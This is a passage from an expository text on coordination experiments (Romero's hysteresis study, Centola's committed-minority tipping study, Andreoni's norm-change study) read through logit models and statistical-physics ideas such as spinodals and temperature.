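For two players at T = 0.1, the probability that both choose high effort falls from 88 to 12 per cent as b rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The preference reverses at the threshold, but the change is smooth, as it must be in a finite group.

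Adding players at the same noise level does not turn this change into a jump. Even if effort were free, twenty players would all choose high effort only 2 per cent of the time. A single lapse loses the benefit, and the number of ways players can lapse grows exponentially with N, while the benefit enters the potential only once. The threshold a = Nb therefore applies to players who rarely lapse rather than to large populations.

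Anderson, Goeree and Holt proved that when players can choose any effort in a range, the logit equilibrium is unique and effort falls as its cost rises. The theory behind the experiment with pairs therefore predicts a gradual decline, but the experiment used only two cost levels, which are too few to tell a gradual decline from a jump.

### Raising the cost and lowering it again

With only two effort levels, the logit equation can have two stable solutions. When it does, the effort players choose at a given cost should depend on whether the cost has been rising or falling. Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested this with 128 students in 32 groups of four, which stayed together for sixty rounds. Each student chose an effort of 6 or 1.5 and earned, in dollars, the lowest effort in the group minus the cost c times her own effort. In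 half the groups, c rose gradually from −0.05 to 1.05 and then fell back, while in the other half it fell first and then rose.

Each group played three rounds at c = 0.5 on the way up and three on the way down. A group counted as choosing high effort only if all four members did.

| Starting cost | Pass through c = 0.5 | Rounds with high group effort |
|---|---|---|
| low | first, cost rising | 85% |
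| low | second, cost falling | 56% |
| high | first, cost falling | 13% |
| high | second, cost rising | 69% |

The effect of history was largest in the first passes, when the rate of high effort in the same game was 85 per cent in groups that started with a low cost and 13 per cent in groups that started with a high cost. For four players, the potential favours high effort only when c is below 1/4, but most groups that started with a low cost still chose high effort at c = 1/2. In the groups that started with a high cost, temporarily lowering the cost raised the rate from 13 to 69 per cent, as the theory of hysteresis predicts.

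In Romero's model, a share x of high-effort players reproduces itself if

T ln[x/(1 − x)] = 4.5(x³ − c).

His condition for hysteresis in groups of four is T < 4.5 × (3/4)⁴, or about 1.42 dollars. x³ is the probability that the other three players all choose high effort.

However, this equation does not explain the whole table. Both passes with falling cost came after a period in which c was above 1 and low effort was best whatever the others did. In the model, only one state remains during such a period, so the population's earlier state has no effect on what happens afterwards. The two figures should therefore be about equal, but they are 56 and 13 per cent. The groups with the higher figure had coordinated on high effort earlier in the session, and their members may have remembered it.

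Differences between people can also look like an effect of history. If cautious people choose low effort throughout, their early choices will predict their later ones even if the early outcome had no influence. Al-Ubaydli therefore assigned precedents at random in a coordination game. He found that they affect later play, but less than naturally arising precedents suggest, partly because attitudes to risk vary. This is less of a problem in Romero's experiment, where the experimenter set how the cost changed over time.

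### Overturning a convention

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, varied the size of a committed minority instead of a payoff. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs saw a picture of a face and each person typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the experimenters added confederates who always used a different one.

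In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five, minorities of 25 to 27 per cent won over between 72 and 100 per cent of the other participants, and a minority of 31 per cent won over all of them. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and a majority adopted the new name only in the group with the extra one.

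This abrupt change corresponds to a spinodal. In a logit model, even a tiny committed minority makes the new name more probable in the long run, because its members act like a bonus for that name. But the old name survives until its minimum disappears. This happens at a minority of one half when T is close to zero and at 25 per cent when T ≈ 0.16, where T is measured in units of the payoff difference between a match and a mismatch.

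Centola and colleagues used a different model, in which people choose the best response to their last dozen or so interactions. It also gives a threshold near 25 per cent, though they stress that this number is not universal. The threshold alone therefore does not show that people follow the logit rule, especially since one can always choose a T that reproduces it.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, let the pressure for change build up without confederates. Participants, mostly in societies of twenty, met in random pairs and chose blue or green. Everyone initially earned more from blue, but their preferences switched to green one by one. A pair who chose different colours paid a penalty, which was greater for the person whose colour was less common.

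The experimenters set a threshold, the share of green users at which people who preferred green would gain by switching to it. When the threshold was 43 per cent, none of six societies abandoned blue, even though everybody would eventually have been better off doing so. At 30 per cent all six switched, and at 23 per cent five of six did. Societies changed rapidly once they passed their threshold.

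Expectations mattered as well as payoffs. With the threshold again at 43 per cent, five of six societies changed after a poll in which members stated which colour they preferred. The poll did not change the payoffs, and therefore did not change any potential. Under the logit rule, it should have had no effect, because players respond only to what others are doing, not to what they expect others to do next.

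### Larger groups and an independent thermometer

None of these experiments shows a transition that sharpens as the population grows. Centola and colleagues found sharpening only in simulations of their model, where the threshold is uncertain in groups of 24 and settles at 24.3 per cent in large populations. Andreoni and colleagues varied group size in their experiment. At the threshold of 43 per cent, three of the six societies of ten people changed, and none of the six societies of twenty did. This fits the theory that small groups should escape more easily from a metastable state, but if group size had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still arise by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

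A larger population can also show that apparent order in a small group is not an ordered phase. If players in the ring with P = 1 revised one at a time at β = 1.5, twenty of them would agree on a colour about 95 per cent of the time, apart from isolated mistakes. A very long ring at the same noise level would break up into red and blue regions of about sixty players each, so the model has no ordered phase.

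In well-mixed populations, a change in the most probable state is hard to observe because the old majority can last for a very long time. Suppose people choose between two equally good formats and 4 per cent of them deviate from the majority, about as many as deviated from best responses in the ring. This corresponds to T ≈ 0.29. The factor exp(ND), which determines how long a majority lasts, is then about 60 for twenty people but close to a billion for a hundred. Comparing the width of the hysteresis loop in groups of different sizes would therefore be more practical than looking for the payoff at which the most probable state changes.

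The experiments also lack a temperature measured independently of the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Mäs and Helbing estimated β from the same choices whose collective outcome they then simulated. Goeree and Holt came closer. They estimated a noise level from games between pairs and used it to predict behaviour in new sessions with groups of three, including a game in which the median effort counts instead of the minimum. Frydman and Nunnari found that noise depends on the range of payoffs, which suggests that such estimates will transfer only between similar games.

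The fluctuation-dissipation theorem offers a stricter test. An experimenter could keep the payoffs fixed and record how much the number of players using a strategy varies, then pay those players a small bonus and record how much the average number changes. The variance divided by the change per unit of bonus gives one value of T, and the frequency of individual errors gives another. If the population follows the Gibbs distribution, the two values should agree.
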